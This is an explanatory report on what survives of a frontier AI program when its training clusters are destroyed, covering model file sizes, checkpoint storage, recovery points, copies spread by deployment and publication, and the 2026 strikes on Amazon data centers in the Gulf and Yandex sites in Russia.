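# What survives of a frontier AI program when its training clusters are destroyed

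## What is a frontier model made of, and which parts have to survive?

A frontier AI program is a company or state project that builds the most capable AI models of its day. Its largest asset is the training cluster, which links many thousands of AI chips to work on a single model for months. The finished model is a set of files totaling only a few terabytes, and a copy can be stored far from the chips that produced it.

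Suppose an attack destroys a state's largest training clusters but leaves its staff and other computers unharmed. Different parts of the program then determine whether the state still has its best model, how much it can use that model, and how soon it can build a better one.

Strategists now discuss such strikes in print. Since 2025, "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" has meant a deterrence regime in which states sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance by cyberattack or, at the extreme, by physical attack on its data centers. In August 2026, *Superpowers and AGI*, from the Washington think tank CNAS, recommended an exercise on when and how the United States might stop China from developing artificial general intelligence (AI at human level on a wide variety of tasks). It ranks missiles and bombs as the last and most dangerous option, in a passage quoted in TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers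 to prevent development of AGI*.

### From training to use

A frontier model is a neural network, a program in which data pass through layers of connected units. Each connection has a number, called a parameter or weight, that sets its strength. Anyone who has the weights and suitable software can run the model. An algorithm sets the weights. It feeds the network an example, measures the error in the output, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, then repeats the process with the next example.

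The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts, describes two main phases of training. In pretraining, the network trains on billions or trillions of examples for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. The result is a base model, which has broad knowledge but makes a poor assistant. In post-training, developers make it a useful one by fine-tuning it on examples of the behavior they want and by applying reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the algorithm reinforces whatever earned a good score. Inference is the use of the model after training, for example to answer a question, and it does not change the weights.

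Pretraining needs a large cluster because the computation would take a small number of chips years to finish. Engineers measure computation in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) gives the usual rule of thumb that pretraining takes about 6 × N × D FLOP, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes an open model from the Allen Institute for AI with 32 billion parameters, whose initial pretraining covered 5.5 trillion tokens. By that rule, it took about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The work ran for 9.5 days on 512 of Nvidia's H100 chips and another 35 days on 1,024 of them. At the same efficiency, one server with eight such chips would have needed about 14 years.

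Frontier runs are far larger. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI news outlet Transformer, cites leaked data suggesting that OpenAI trained GPT-4, released in 2023, on about 25,000 chips of an older type for 90 to 100 days. It also includes an estimate that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, roughly a thousand times the Olmo run, would take at least 200,000 chips.

Those chips normally have to work together. Each training step starts from the weights produced by the previous one, so the steps cannot run at the same time. Extra chips speed up the run only by sharing the work within a step, and they need very fast links to exchange results before the next step begins. The length of a run is also limited in practice. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the computing behind AI, sees economic reasons against runs longer than about nine months, and it finds that frontier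 training times have grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020.

What counts as a large cluster changes quickly, though. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could complete 23 runs of GPT-4's size every month. A state that kept one such site could keep training many 2023-generation models, even if it could not train models at the current frontier.

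The published figures for post-training are much smaller. It took about 9 of the 56 days that Olmo 3 needed from start to finish. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes a model that cost about €500,000 to train, with post-training using about 4,000 of 250,000 chip-hours on 4 to 16 servers. These figures probably understate what a frontier program needs, because developers repeat each stage many times before they settle on a recipe. In *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) found that trial work took more than 91 percent of the computing in every post-training stage of Olmo 3. Recent gains in capability have also come increasingly from post-training, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so the leading companies have reason to run it on large clusters for months.

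Post-training is easier to divide than pretraining. In reinforcement learning, the model first produces attempts at tasks, which is ordinary inference. This step used 87 percent of the energy in the post-training specific to Olmo's larger reasoning model, and the chips that updated the weights were idle about three quarters of the time, waiting for attempts.

Inference needs no large cluster. Producing one token takes roughly two operations per parameter, so a 10,000-token answer from the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model takes about 6.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. The compute used for the model's initial pretraining would be enough for more than 1.6 billion such answers. Different users' questions are independent, so servers in different cities can work on them without exchanging anything, and each site needs only enough chips to hold and run one copy of the weights. The Modern War Institute at West Point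 estimates that the infrastructure that serves a model needs about half as much power as a training facility. That figure makes sense for a service with a very large number of users, but the model can run on less.

### What a frontier program owns

During training, developers periodically save the model to disk as a checkpoint. A checkpoint that holds only the weights, in a form ready for use, is enough to run the model, and these files are called the program's deployable weights. A full training state holds everything needed to continue the run exactly where it stopped. The largest addition is the optimizer state. Adam, a widely used training algorithm, keeps two running averages for each parameter, one of its recent gradients (how steeply the error rises or falls as the parameter changes) and one of their squares, and uses both to calculate how far to move the parameter next.

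A full training state also records the position in the data and in the training schedule. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), which describes a small Tamil-language model, shows why that matters. For most of the run, its developers held the learning rate, which scales each correction to the weights, constant. After 43.5 billion tokens, they simultaneously began to lower it, changed the mix of data and doubled the length of text that the model processed at once. The weights alone don't record where in such a plan a run stopped. The team had learned to take saving seriously after losing the final checkpoint of its first model when the machine shut itself down.

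Training data are also partly a product of computation. Morrison and colleagues report that the developers of Olmo 3 used about 4.9 million chip-hours on the Frontier supercomputer to generate synthetic examples and filter training prompts. A program that loses such data has to find the computing power to make them again.

Experiment records are the logs and measurements from trial runs, such as which data mixtures helped and which settings made training fail. These runs account for most of the computing a program has done. Excluding data generation, Olmo 3 took 8.34 million chip-hours, of which 6.85 million went into development and only 1.49 million into the final runs. The pattern seems to hold at larger companies. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) used financial disclosures to estimate the final runs' share at three AI companies,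 which Morrison and colleagues report as 10 to 23 percent. A program that still had its records could skip much of the earlier search when rebuilding the same model, but it would need new experiments to build a better one.

Training code runs the training process, and serving code runs the finished model for users. Surviving staff could rewrite either, but it would take time. If a program encrypts its files, a copy is useless without the decryption key. The program also depends on things its staff know that nobody wrote down, and on power for its chips.

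The table lists these assets against five uses. Improving a model here means giving it more post-training. Distilling a model means training a new one, the student, on the outputs of the existing one, the teacher.

| Asset | Run | Improve | Distill | Resume an interrupted run | Start afresh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployable weights | Essential | Essential | Essential, as the teacher | Part of the training state; alone, they allow only an inexact restart | Not needed |
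| Full training state | Not needed | Useful | Not needed | Essential for an exact restart | Not needed |
| Training data | Not needed | Tasks or examples for the new skill | Prompts for the teacher | Essential, in the original order | Essential |
| Training and serving code | Serving code | Training code; serving code for reinforcement learning | Both | Training code, ideally the same version | Training code |
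| Experiment records | Not needed | Useful | Useful | Useful if the run becomes unstable | Save many trial runs |
| Decryption keys | For encrypted weights | For encrypted weights and data | For encrypted weights and data | For the encrypted training state and data | For encrypted data and code |
| Staff | A few engineers | Researchers and engineers | Researchers and engineers | Engineers who know the run | The full team |
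| Chips | Enough to hold one copy of the weights | From a few servers to a cluster | Enough to run the teacher and train the student | A comparable cluster, or much more time | A large cluster for months |
| Power | For a few servers or more | In step with the chips | In step with the chips | For the whole cluster | For the whole cluster, for months |

Weights are the hardest of these to replace after such an attack. A country can buy chips and its engineers can rewrite code, but to recover lost weights it has to repeat the training run, and it no longer has the clusters to do so. A full training state is most valuable during a run, when it may represent months of work on the next model. After the run, the deployable weights serve most purposes.

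### The model, its work and its successors

A state keeps its best model after an attack if one copy of the weight files survives on a disk that staff can reach, and they still have the decryption key. If no copy survives, the state falls back on its next best model or on an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download.

How much work that model can do depends on the chips and power that remain. With a tenth of the chips, the state gets roughly a tenth of the answers, each as good as before. But reasoning systems, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, do better on hard problems when they can compute for longer. A state short of chips may have to limit that reasoning, which would reduce the quality of the answers as well as their number. The amount of work matters because having a model is of little use in itself. CNAS argues that a state with artificial general intelligence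 would still have to apply it before it gained any wealth, power or influence.

A state that loses its training clusters may still have considerable computing power elsewhere. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 10 to 15 percent of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced frontier developers together probably used less than half. These are global shares, so they do not show how much compute any one state would have left. Some of the chips those developers do not use may also be in the same buildings as the destroyed clusters.

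How quickly a program produces better models depends on the chips it uses for experiments as well as those it uses for large training runs. Epoch AI found that most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to research and experiments rather than final training runs. An attack that spared the chips used for experiments would therefore let much of the research continue, but the program would have nowhere to carry out the resulting large run. The delay may not show for some time, since the surviving model would work as before. Meanwhile, rivals would keep building. OpenAI's compute commitments for 2026, for example, are about $50 billion, roughly triple its 2025 budget.

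A surviving chip can run the current model for users or help train a new one, but not both at once. If the state gathers more chips for training, it gets the next model sooner but less work from the current one. This tradeoff is smaller when the current model does AI research, because some of the chips running it then help develop its successor.

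## How large are the files, and where are the copies kept?

The size of a frontier model's files largely determines how easily a developer can keep a copy out of an attack's reach.

### A model with one trillion parameters

The weights of a model with one trillion parameters fill 2 terabytes (TB) when each weight is stored in 16 bits (two bytes). Several models that companies published in 2025 and 2026 are close to this size. Developers can also store each weight in fewer bits, a technique called quantization. The same weights then take 1 TB at 8 bits and 0.5 TB at 4 bits.

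A full training state is much larger. Han, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *TierCheck*, count 14 bytes per parameter in a typical run with the Adam algorithm. Two bytes hold the 16-bit weight that the chips use for most calculations. Four hold a 32-bit master copy of that weight, which training needs because a very small correction would round away to nothing at 16 bits. The last eight hold Adam's two running averages, at four bytes each. For the example model, the total is 14 TB.

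The exact figure depends on the software and the training algorithm. *Multi-tier checkpointing*, part of the manual for Google's MaxText training library, gives a rule of thumb of 12 bytes per parameter. This covers the master copy and the two averages but not the 16-bit weights, which software can recreate by rounding the master copy. The Chinese company Moonshot AI trained its one-trillion-parameter model with an algorithm called Muon, according to its paper *Kimi K2*. Muon keeps one running average for most parameters where Adam keeps two, so by the same count the model's full state, including the 16-bit weights, would take about 10 TB.

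The rest of a training state takes up little space. *ByteCheckpoint* (Wan, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes how ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, saves its training runs. The files record the position in the training schedule and the states of the random-number generator and the data loader, the program that feeds text to the chips. The data loader's state includes text it has read but not yet passed on. In one example this came to about 1 gigabyte, less than a ten-thousandth of 14 TB.

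The table shows how long each set of files would take to cross a 10-gigabit-per-second link running at full speed and carrying nothing else.

| Files of the example model | Bytes per parameter | Size | Time at 10 gigabits a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights at 4 bits | 0.5 | 0.5 TB | 7 minutes |
| Weights at 8 bits | 1 | 1 TB | 13 minutes |
| Weights at 16 bits | 2 | 2 TB | 27 minutes |
| Full training state (Adam) | 14 | 14 TB | 3.1 hours |

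Ten gigabits a second is slow for the industry. Wan and colleagues tested their system on servers that each had a network card rated at 200 gigabits a second, which could in principle send the full training state in under ten minutes. A developer could also move the state without a network. The largest hard disks on sale hold more than 14 TB, so the whole state would fit on one disk that a person could carry out of the building.

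### How the example compares with real models

Several developers publish the sizes of their models. Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4* (2026) lists 1.05 trillion parameters for the French company's latest large model, up from 675 billion in *Mistral Large 3* (2025) eleven months earlier. *Red Lines* (Remler 2026), a CNAS report, gives 744 billion for GLM-5, from the Chinese developer Zhipu. The research firm SemiAnalysis lists DeepSeek-V4-Pro, another Chinese model, at 1.6 trillion, or 1.7 trillion in the August 2026 version. Moonshot's Kimi K3, from July 2026, has 2.8 trillion.

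| Model | Date | Parameters | Weights at 8 bits (calculated) | Full training state at 14 bytes (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | December 2025 | 675 billion | 0.7 TB | 9.5 TB |
| GLM-5 | February 2026 | 744 billion | 0.7 TB | 10.4 TB |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 1 trillion | 1 TB | 14 TB |
| Mistral Large 4 | November 2026 | 1.05 trillion | 1.1 TB | 14.7 TB |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 1.6 TB | 22.4 TB |
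| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 2.8 TB | 39.2 TB |

The last column is a rough guide because it assumes that every developer used Adam in the standard way, and Moonshot did not for Kimi K2.

The arithmetic can be checked against Kimi K3, whose files are public. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, noted on the day of release that they take up 1.56 TB. Moonshot distributes the weights at 4 bits each, and multiplying that by the number of parameters gives 1.4 TB. The difference is probably due to the scaling factors stored alongside the 4-bit weights and to parts of the model kept at higher precision. At 10 gigabits a second, copying the whole model would take about 21 minutes.

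Many of these models are "mixtures of experts", networks that contain many sub-networks and use only a few of them for each token. Kimi K3 has 896 experts in a layer and selects 16 at a time, so it uses only 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters for each token. This saves computing but not storage, because the next token may need different experts, so a copy of the model has to include all of them.

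OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the parameter counts or file sizes of their leading models, so every figure for those models is an estimate. Kimi K3, an open model not far behind them, gives a rough idea of scale at 1.56 TB. In Moonshot's own comparison with closed models of mid-2026, published on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, K3 scored 93.5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, against 94.1 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On Humanity's Last Exam, a broader and harder test, it scored 43.5 without tools against 53.3 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The closed models could be several times larger than K3, but even a model with 10 trillion parameters would need only 10 TB for its weights at 8 bits and 140 TB for a full training state. Over the same 10-gigabit link, the weights would take a little over two hours to transfer and the training state about 31 hours.

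Training data take more space than either the weights or the full training state. Wan and colleagues cite 14.8 trillion tokens for DeepSeek-V3, a model from late 2024, and Moonshot used 15.5 trillion for Kimi K2. At roughly four bytes of English text per token, 15 trillion tokens take up about 60 TB. That is 30 times the size of the example model's 16-bit weights and about four times its full training state. Sending it over the 10-gigabit link would take about 13 hours. The 60 TB covers only the cleaned text used in training. The raw web pages it came from take up far more space, and so do images and video.

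Token counts are not strictly comparable between models because developers divide text into tokens differently. *Motif 3* (2026) reports pretraining on about 12.5 trillion tokens, but some of its tokens cover several words. The same text would come to more than 15 trillion tokens with any of the other tokenizers its developers compared. The run also changed its mix of sources at every training step, so repeating it exactly would require that schedule as well as the text.

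### Where a training run saves its progress

Large clusters break down often, so developers designed their saving routines around that. Meta's 2024 training run for Llama 3 stopped 466 times in 54 days. Han and colleagues report that 419 of those stops were unexpected, or about one every three hours. In *Save early and often with multi-tier checkpointing*, Messer and Kakurin (2025) likewise expect a failure every few hours in the largest clusters.

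After a failure, the run goes back to its latest checkpoint and repeats everything it had done since. Saving more often reduces the amount of repeated work. Google engineers Messer and Kakurin give the example of a week-long job on 1,000 rented machines at $88 an hour each. If better checkpointing let the machines do 6.5 percent more useful work, the customer would save almost $1 million.

Saving that often to storage outside the cluster is difficult because thousands of machines have to send their files at once. Google's customers could once write a checkpoint only every 30 minutes, and after a failure they could wait up to another 30 minutes to get the files back. Engineers now save checkpoints in several places at different intervals. Google Cloud's *Train large-scale machine learning models on GKE with Multi-Tier Checkpointing* describes one such system.

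In this system, each machine first saves a copy to its own memory, which takes very little time. The sample settings in MaxText's manual do this every 10 training steps. Another common place for the copy is a solid-state disk in the same machine, which Google Cloud gives as an example of local storage. If only the software crashes, the machine can reload the local copy and continue training.

The second copy goes to another machine in the cluster, in case the first one breaks. Han and colleagues choose a machine in the same rack (a cabinet that holds a stack of servers), because data travel fastest over that distance and whole racks seldom fail. Google's software picks one "near" machine and one "far" machine. The far one sits in a different block of the same cluster, so that a single fault is less likely to disable both.

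Less often, the system copies a complete checkpoint to persistent storage, which keeps its contents without power. Google Cloud advises customers to leave at least 30 minutes between these backups. In the system Han and colleagues describe, only this copy survives when a whole rack fails.

The copies inside the cluster would be of little use to anyone searching the ruins. Memory loses its contents when the power goes out, so the first two copies may disappear even if the building survives. Each machine also holds only a fragment of the checkpoint. In MaxText's example, a 70-billion-parameter model has an 840-gigabyte checkpoint, and each of 32 machines saves about 26 gigabytes of it. In Han and colleagues' system, the frequent saves contain only the changes since the last complete checkpoint and cannot be used without it.

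If only part of a cluster is destroyed, the machines that keep their power might hold a complete set of files between them. Large runs often train several identical copies of the model side by side on different text, and the machines running different copies can save identical files. Many runs divide the optimizer state among the copies, however, and then the surviving machines would have the weights but not all of the optimizer state.

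Engineers commonly call the persistent storage "remote", which only means that the training machines reach it over a network. Han and colleagues use the word for Amazon's cloud storage and also for Lustre, a file system that operators often install next to the chips for speed. Wan and colleagues describe ByteDance's storage system in detail but don't say where the disks are. According to MaxText's manual, the cloud storage must cover at least a "region", a group of data centers in one area, and the sample settings put it in the same region as the chips. Customers can also choose storage that spans several regions. Regional storage would probably survive an attack on one building, but it might not survive an attack on every data center in the area.

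The table shows which copies survive each event. The first three outcome columns are based on Han and colleagues' reasoning about ordinary failures. The last is an inference from where the copies are kept.

| Location of the copy | Software crashes | One machine breaks | A whole rack fails | An attack destroys the cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory of the same machine | Survives | Lost | Lost | Lost |
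| Memory of a neighbor in the same rack | Survives | Survives | Lost | Lost |
| Memory of a machine in another part of the cluster | Survives | Survives | Usually survives | Lost |
| Storage in the same building | Survives | Survives | Survives | Probably lost |
| Cloud storage in the same region | Survives | Survives | Survives | Depends on how far the attack extends |
| Cloud storage in a distant region | Survives | Survives | Survives | Survives |

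Developers also keep many older checkpoints. ByteDance preserves all of its checkpoint files so that engineers can trace what happened in a run, and it moves the older ones from solid-state disks to cheaper hard disks. Its storage system holds hundreds of petabytes (a petabyte is 1,000 TB), and a frontier run could use a large share of that. If the developer of the example model saved a 14 TB checkpoint every 30 minutes for 90 days and deleted nothing, it would have 4,320 checkpoints, totaling about 60 petabytes.

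Google Cloud's software never deletes the backups it writes, so customers must decide which ones to keep. The sample policy in its instructions keeps 24 hourly, 7 daily and 5 weekly copies, along with every monthly one. After 90 days that would come to roughly 40 checkpoints, or about 550 TB for the example model. Training could resume from any of them if the newer ones were gone.

### How much work an attack would erase

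The age of the newest surviving copy is the recovery point, and any training done since that copy was made is lost. The term comes from disaster recovery. ITPro's *What does disaster recovery look like in an AI-centric world?* explains that a "recovery point objective" is the amount of data loss an organization can tolerate. Planners set a separate target, the recovery time objective, for how long restoring a service should take. A developer whose training cluster is destroyed might lose only an hour of work but have nowhere to continue training for years.

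Suppose the example model is in a 90-day run on 100,000 chips, and its developer sends a full training state to a distant region every 30 minutes. On a link of 100 gigabits a second, each copy takes about 19 minutes to arrive. An attack would destroy the most work just before a copy finishes arriving, because the newest complete copy would then hold the run's state from 49 minutes earlier. The lost work would be about 81,000 chip-hours, which is around 5 percent of what the final runs of Olmo 3 took and less than 0.05 percent of the example run.

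To send a 14 TB copy every 30 minutes, the developer needs a steady 62 gigabits a second for backups alone. A 10-gigabit link could not keep up, because each copy would take 3.1 hours to send. If the developer sent copies back to back over that slower link, it could lose up to 6.2 hours of training. The next table extends the calculation to less frequent copies.

| Copies to a distant region | Link speed (gigabits a second) | Most work lost | Share of a 90-day run |
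|---|---|---|---|
| Every 30 minutes | 100 | 49 minutes | 0.04 percent |
| One after another | 10 | 6.2 hours | 0.3 percent |
| Daily | 10 | 27 hours | 1.3 percent |
| Weekly | 10 | 7.1 days | 8 percent |
| None | – | Up to 90 days | Up to 100 percent |

Even weekly copies would therefore save more than nine tenths of a nearly finished run. The serious loss occurs when every copy of the full training state is stored near the cluster. Frontier developers do not normally disclose where they send training backups or how often, so an outsider cannot tell which row applies to a given run. Developers already save complete checkpoints at regular intervals to recover from broken chips, but a developer that worries only about ordinary failures has little reason to send them to another part of the country.

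The recovery point matters only while the files are changing. The weights stay the same once training ends, so any copy made after that is as good as the latest one.

### Copies that exist because people use the model

Developers make many copies of a model for reasons unrelated to disasters, starting during training. Wan and colleagues counted how often, over six months, ByteDance's software had to rearrange a saved checkpoint to fit a different set of chips. It did so 1,870 times to resume pretraining, 13,080 times to move a model to another training stage and 19,844 times to test one. The tests ran on separate chips, which first had to load the model. About 5 percent of these operations were for resuming pretraining. The rest put the model on machines other than those that had been training it, though these may have been on the same site.

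Deploying a model spreads copies of its weights to more sites. Every site that serves users holds at least one complete set in its chips' memory and normally keeps another on disk so that it can restart its servers. Companies have a commercial reason to use many sites. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) explains that running inference near users gives them faster answers and reduces the cost of moving data, whereas training can take place almost anywhere.

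Open-weight models show most clearly how quickly copies spread. On the day Moonshot released Kimi K3, Willison found seven providers offering it through OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to companies that run models. eWeek's *Mistral 3 Launches for Open AI Era* lists four places to get Mistral's models: the company's own platform, Amazon's cloud, Microsoft's cloud and Hugging Face. These counts of sellers don't show how many separate sites hold copies, because two providers may rent chips in the same building, and a cloud company may forward requests to servers elsewhere.

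For closed models, the evidence is more indirect. A company that serves a model from several data centers must have the weights in each of them, but companies seldom say which ones. Brookings lists model weights among the valuable assets in advanced AI data centers and notes that American AI infrastructure already operates overseas, but it does not say where any particular model's weights are. One can therefore only infer from how companies serve models that a widely used closed model is stored in several cities, and probably in more than one country. The inference is strong for a model with hundreds of millions of users but weak for one offered to a few selected customers.

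Some government networks have no connection to the public internet, so a model used inside one must run on servers there, with its weights stored on them. A government with a frontier model installed this way has a copy that does not depend on the developer's data centers. Such installations may be secret, and the public record is unlikely to show how many there are or how recent their models are.

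Copies abroad survive an attack that covers a whole country, but their owner may not still be able to use them. Brookings notes that foreign data centers operate under local law, and that governments there may be able to compel companies to hand over data or change their operations. During a war, a host government might also refuse to let the weights leave, or shut the site down to stay out of the conflict.

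Deployment copies contain only the model's weights, often quantized, so they cannot be used to restart an interrupted training run exactly. A developer could therefore lose the model it was training in a single attack and still have every model it has released.

### Retired and published models

Retired models don't need copies at inference sites, so they survive only if someone chooses to keep them. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of all its publicly released models, and of future models in significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. Its reasons were unrelated to attacks and included letting researchers study old models, being able to bring them back for users who valued them, and the possibility that models have interests of their own.

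Anthropic called preserving model weights a small and inexpensive step, which fits the file sizes above. Keeping a model available is expensive because each one in service takes up chips. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* reports the first full retirement under the new process, on January 5, 2026. In *Model deprecations*, the company repeats its promise to preserve weights and says it hopes to make past models publicly available again. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that these steps went beyond anything he had seen at other AI companies.

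The commitment is good evidence that old weights exist, but weaker evidence that they would survive an attack. Anthropic does not say how many copies it keeps or how far apart they are. Two disks in one building would satisfy the commitment, but a single attack could destroy both. The commitment also covers only weights, so Anthropic can delete the optimizer state of a finished run without violating it.

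Published models are the hardest to destroy. Remler counts at least seven Chinese developers whose advanced systems anyone can download. The page for Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K2* (2025) shows what appear to be download counts for each version, the highest about 220,000. The number of complete copies is probably much lower, because some users download the same model repeatedly, others need only a few of the files, and few people own hardware that can run a trillion-parameter model. But a handful of copies in different countries is enough for the weights to survive any strike.

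Users also republish the models. Hugging Face's *Duplicate from moonshotai/Kimi-K2-Instruct-0905* is a user's full copy of one version of Kimi K2 under another name. Such a duplicate helps if the original page disappears, but it may add no protection against physical damage, because a hosting site can store identical files once and show them on several pages. A version that another company has processed is better evidence of a separate copy. NVIDIA (2026) published a quantized version of DeepSeek-V4-Pro in August. To make it, NVIDIA must have had DeepSeek's weights on machines it owned or rented.

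This protection covers only what a developer publishes. An open-weight release usually consists of deployable weights and sometimes includes the base model, as Moonshot's Kimi K2 release did. The developer normally keeps the optimizer state, most of the training data, and any stronger unreleased model to itself.

An unreleased model probably has the fewest copies, though it may be the most capable model the developer has. When it finishes training, it is stored in the training cluster, on the machines used to test it and wherever the developer keeps backups. It has not yet been copied to inference sites, cloud partners or members of the public. If the cluster is destroyed, the model's survival could depend on whether the developer had already sent a few terabytes of backup to another city.

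## What has happened to data and AI systems in data centers hit so far?

In 2026, drones and missiles hit working data centers in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Bahrain, Russia and Ukraine. A fire did similar damage in South Korea in 2025. Most of these buildings held ordinary customer or government data. The main exceptions were two sites that housed the supercomputers on which the Russian technology company Yandex trains its language models.

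### Amazon in the UAE and Bahrain

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, groups its data centers into regions and divides each region into availability zones. Each zone is one or more data centers, and if one zone fails, the others in the region should keep working. The UAE region has three zones.

In early March, Iran began striking Gulf states that host American bases, after the United States and Israel attacked it. AWS (2026) reported in its public status log that objects struck a data center in one UAE zone on March 1, starting a fire, and that the fire department cut the power. About 18 hours later, a second UAE zone lost power, and so did a zone in Bahrain. AWS then confirmed that drones had directly hit two of its UAE buildings and that another had struck near one of its buildings in Bahrain.

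AWS described structural damage, disrupted power and water damage from firefighting. It did not say how many servers it had lost. In April a second zone in Bahrain failed, which took the whole region offline. Cruise missiles later hit the Bahrain site, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers*. Iranian state media claimed the site was destroyed, but AWS has not said so.

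AWS's estimates of the repair time grew quickly. On March 1 it expected to recover the first UAE zone within hours, and on March 2 it expected to need at least a day. By April 30 the estimate for the region was several months. On September 15 AWS announced that it was "unable to restore access to the resources and data hosted exclusively" in that first zone. It was still working on the other two zones.

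The loss in Bahrain was larger. Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026) quotes a second statement from the same day, in which AWS gave up on recovering all data stored only in the Bahrain region. The losses covered one zone in the UAE and the entire Bahrain region, though some later coverage, including an overview in Mint, describes them as data held at "two affected facilities". AWS has not said how much data was lost, and its wording leaves unclear whether the disks burned or survive but can't be read.

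AWS's main storage service, S3, spreads data across the zones of a region so that it can withstand the total loss of one. S3 continued to operate normally after the first UAE zone failed, but when the second failed, customers could no longer read or write data reliably. Within two days they could save new files and read them back, but access to older files still depended on repairs to the damaged buildings. AWS said the damage in Bahrain exceeded what its regional services could withstand. Keeping backups in several buildings of one region therefore protects a developer well against one strike, but much less against a series of strikes.

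Most customers resumed work elsewhere "by restoring backups or copying data that remained accessible", AWS said in September. Customers in Bahrain had time to do this because the second zone failed several weeks after the first. AWS began telling them to leave after the first failure, and most had moved before the second, according to *Amazon's AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*, a Reuters report in The Times of Israel. AWS said it had exhausted every option for the data that had not moved by then.

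MongoDB runs its customers' databases on Amazon's servers. Its incident log, *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026), describes the databases still in Bahrain as out of operation and impossible to move or restore from backup. An attack on several training clusters at once might leave no time to move files, in which case only copies already stored elsewhere would remain.

AWS's log lists two AI services among those disrupted in the UAE: Bedrock, through which customers use models from several AI companies, and SageMaker, which customers use to train and run models. Amazon also offers Bedrock in other regions, so a customer who lost access to a model in the UAE could use a copy in Europe or the United States. But a model that a customer had trained and stored only in the damaged zone would be gone.

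### Yandex in Russia

Drones hit three of Yandex's five large data centers within four nights. Yandex is Russia's largest technology company and develops YandexGPT, one of the country's leading language models, and Alice AI, an assistant that people use through a chat app and smart speakers. Meduza (2026), republishing an investigation by the science outlet T-invariant, dates the strikes to the nights of October 7–8 in Sasovo, October 8–9 in Kaluga and October 10–11 in Vladimir. Ukraine's president did not explicitly claim the strikes, but said that Russia had been hitting Ukrainian data centers and that Ukraine was responding.

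The Sasovo strike started a large fire and stopped all work at the site. Yandex said the attack on Kaluga, its largest data center, completely disabled several modules. The Vladimir site also shut down entirely. UA.News' *Drone strikes could have disabled all three of Yandex's supercomputers* repeats a rule of thumb that the news site The Bell attributes to a source who knows Yandex's systems: Yandex can cope with losing one data center, has serious problems after losing two, and may be unable to run its core services after losing three.

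#### The supercomputers

Sasovo housed the supercomputers Chervonenkis and Lyapunov, and Vladimir housed Galushkin. All three use Nvidia's A100 chips and date from 2020 and 2021. They are small by current standards. On the June 2026 list of the world's fastest supercomputers, Chervonenkis ranked 101st, Galushkin 134th and Lyapunov 161st. A source quoted by the Russian technology site CNews (2026) described them as independent machines rather than parts of one large cluster. They would still be hard to replace, because sanctions restrict Russia's access to advanced chips.

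Accounts of their condition conflict. Four computing specialists told T-invariant that Yandex's computing capacity had suffered serious damage. They based this on the buildings' cooling systems, in which fans draw in outside air, filter it and blow it past the servers. In a fire, that air carries soot. Carbon conducts electricity, so particles that settle between a circuit board's closely spaced contacts can cause short circuits. Combustion products can also corrode the metal. T-invariant concluded that cleaning could take months and that replacing damaged chips could take years.

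On October 26, Yandex said that all three machines were unharmed and that it had moved them. The Moscow Times' *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says* (2026) reports that this was the company's first comment on the machines since the attacks began. Yandex said they would return to running its services and training its models "once brought back online", but gave no date.

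Neither account is conclusive. The specialists' explanation is plausible, but it is based on how smoke affects machines cooled in this way, not on an inspection. Yandex could inspect the machines, but it has investors to reassure and an enemy that might strike again, so it has reason to play down any damage. A working restart would be better evidence than either account. By both accounts, the three machines were out of use for more than two weeks after the strikes.

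#### The models

YandexGPT and Alice AI came back much sooner. The Alice chat assistant was still partly working on October 9, after the first two strikes. Its team said that some functions were unavailable and answers could take longer than usual, and blamed serious damage to two data centers, according to the regional news agency Tatar-inform (2026).

By October 14, three days after the last strike, most of Yandex's AI services for business customers were running. A company notice reproduced in Vesti.ru's *Yandex Cloud* lists YandexGPT 5 and 5.1 and two versions of the Alice model as available again. It also lists the Chinese open-weight models DeepSeek and Qwen, and the service customers use to fine-tune models. The Belarusian technology site kv.by reported that Alice's "Expert" mode for difficult tasks had returned to the consumer app by mid-October.

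The services that stayed offline suggest that Yandex was short of machines rather than files. Customers still could not rent a server reserved for their own model or submit large batches of requests, and Yandex warned of limits on new resources. One search service accepted some types of request only between midnight and 6 a.m., when demand is low. Yandex could not have offered the models at all if it had lost their weights.

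Yandex has not named the hardware that ran the models. It was almost certainly not the supercomputers, which were still offline on October 26. Russia's digital minister said that Yandex had moved key systems to reserve sites prepared in advance, and that his ministry had helped it find more space. ServerNews (2026), a Russian trade outlet, also reports that Yandex credited its years of work on distributed infrastructure and backups. The company still had two large data centers near Moscow. It also arranged for some cloud customers to move to three competing providers, which may have freed servers for its own use.

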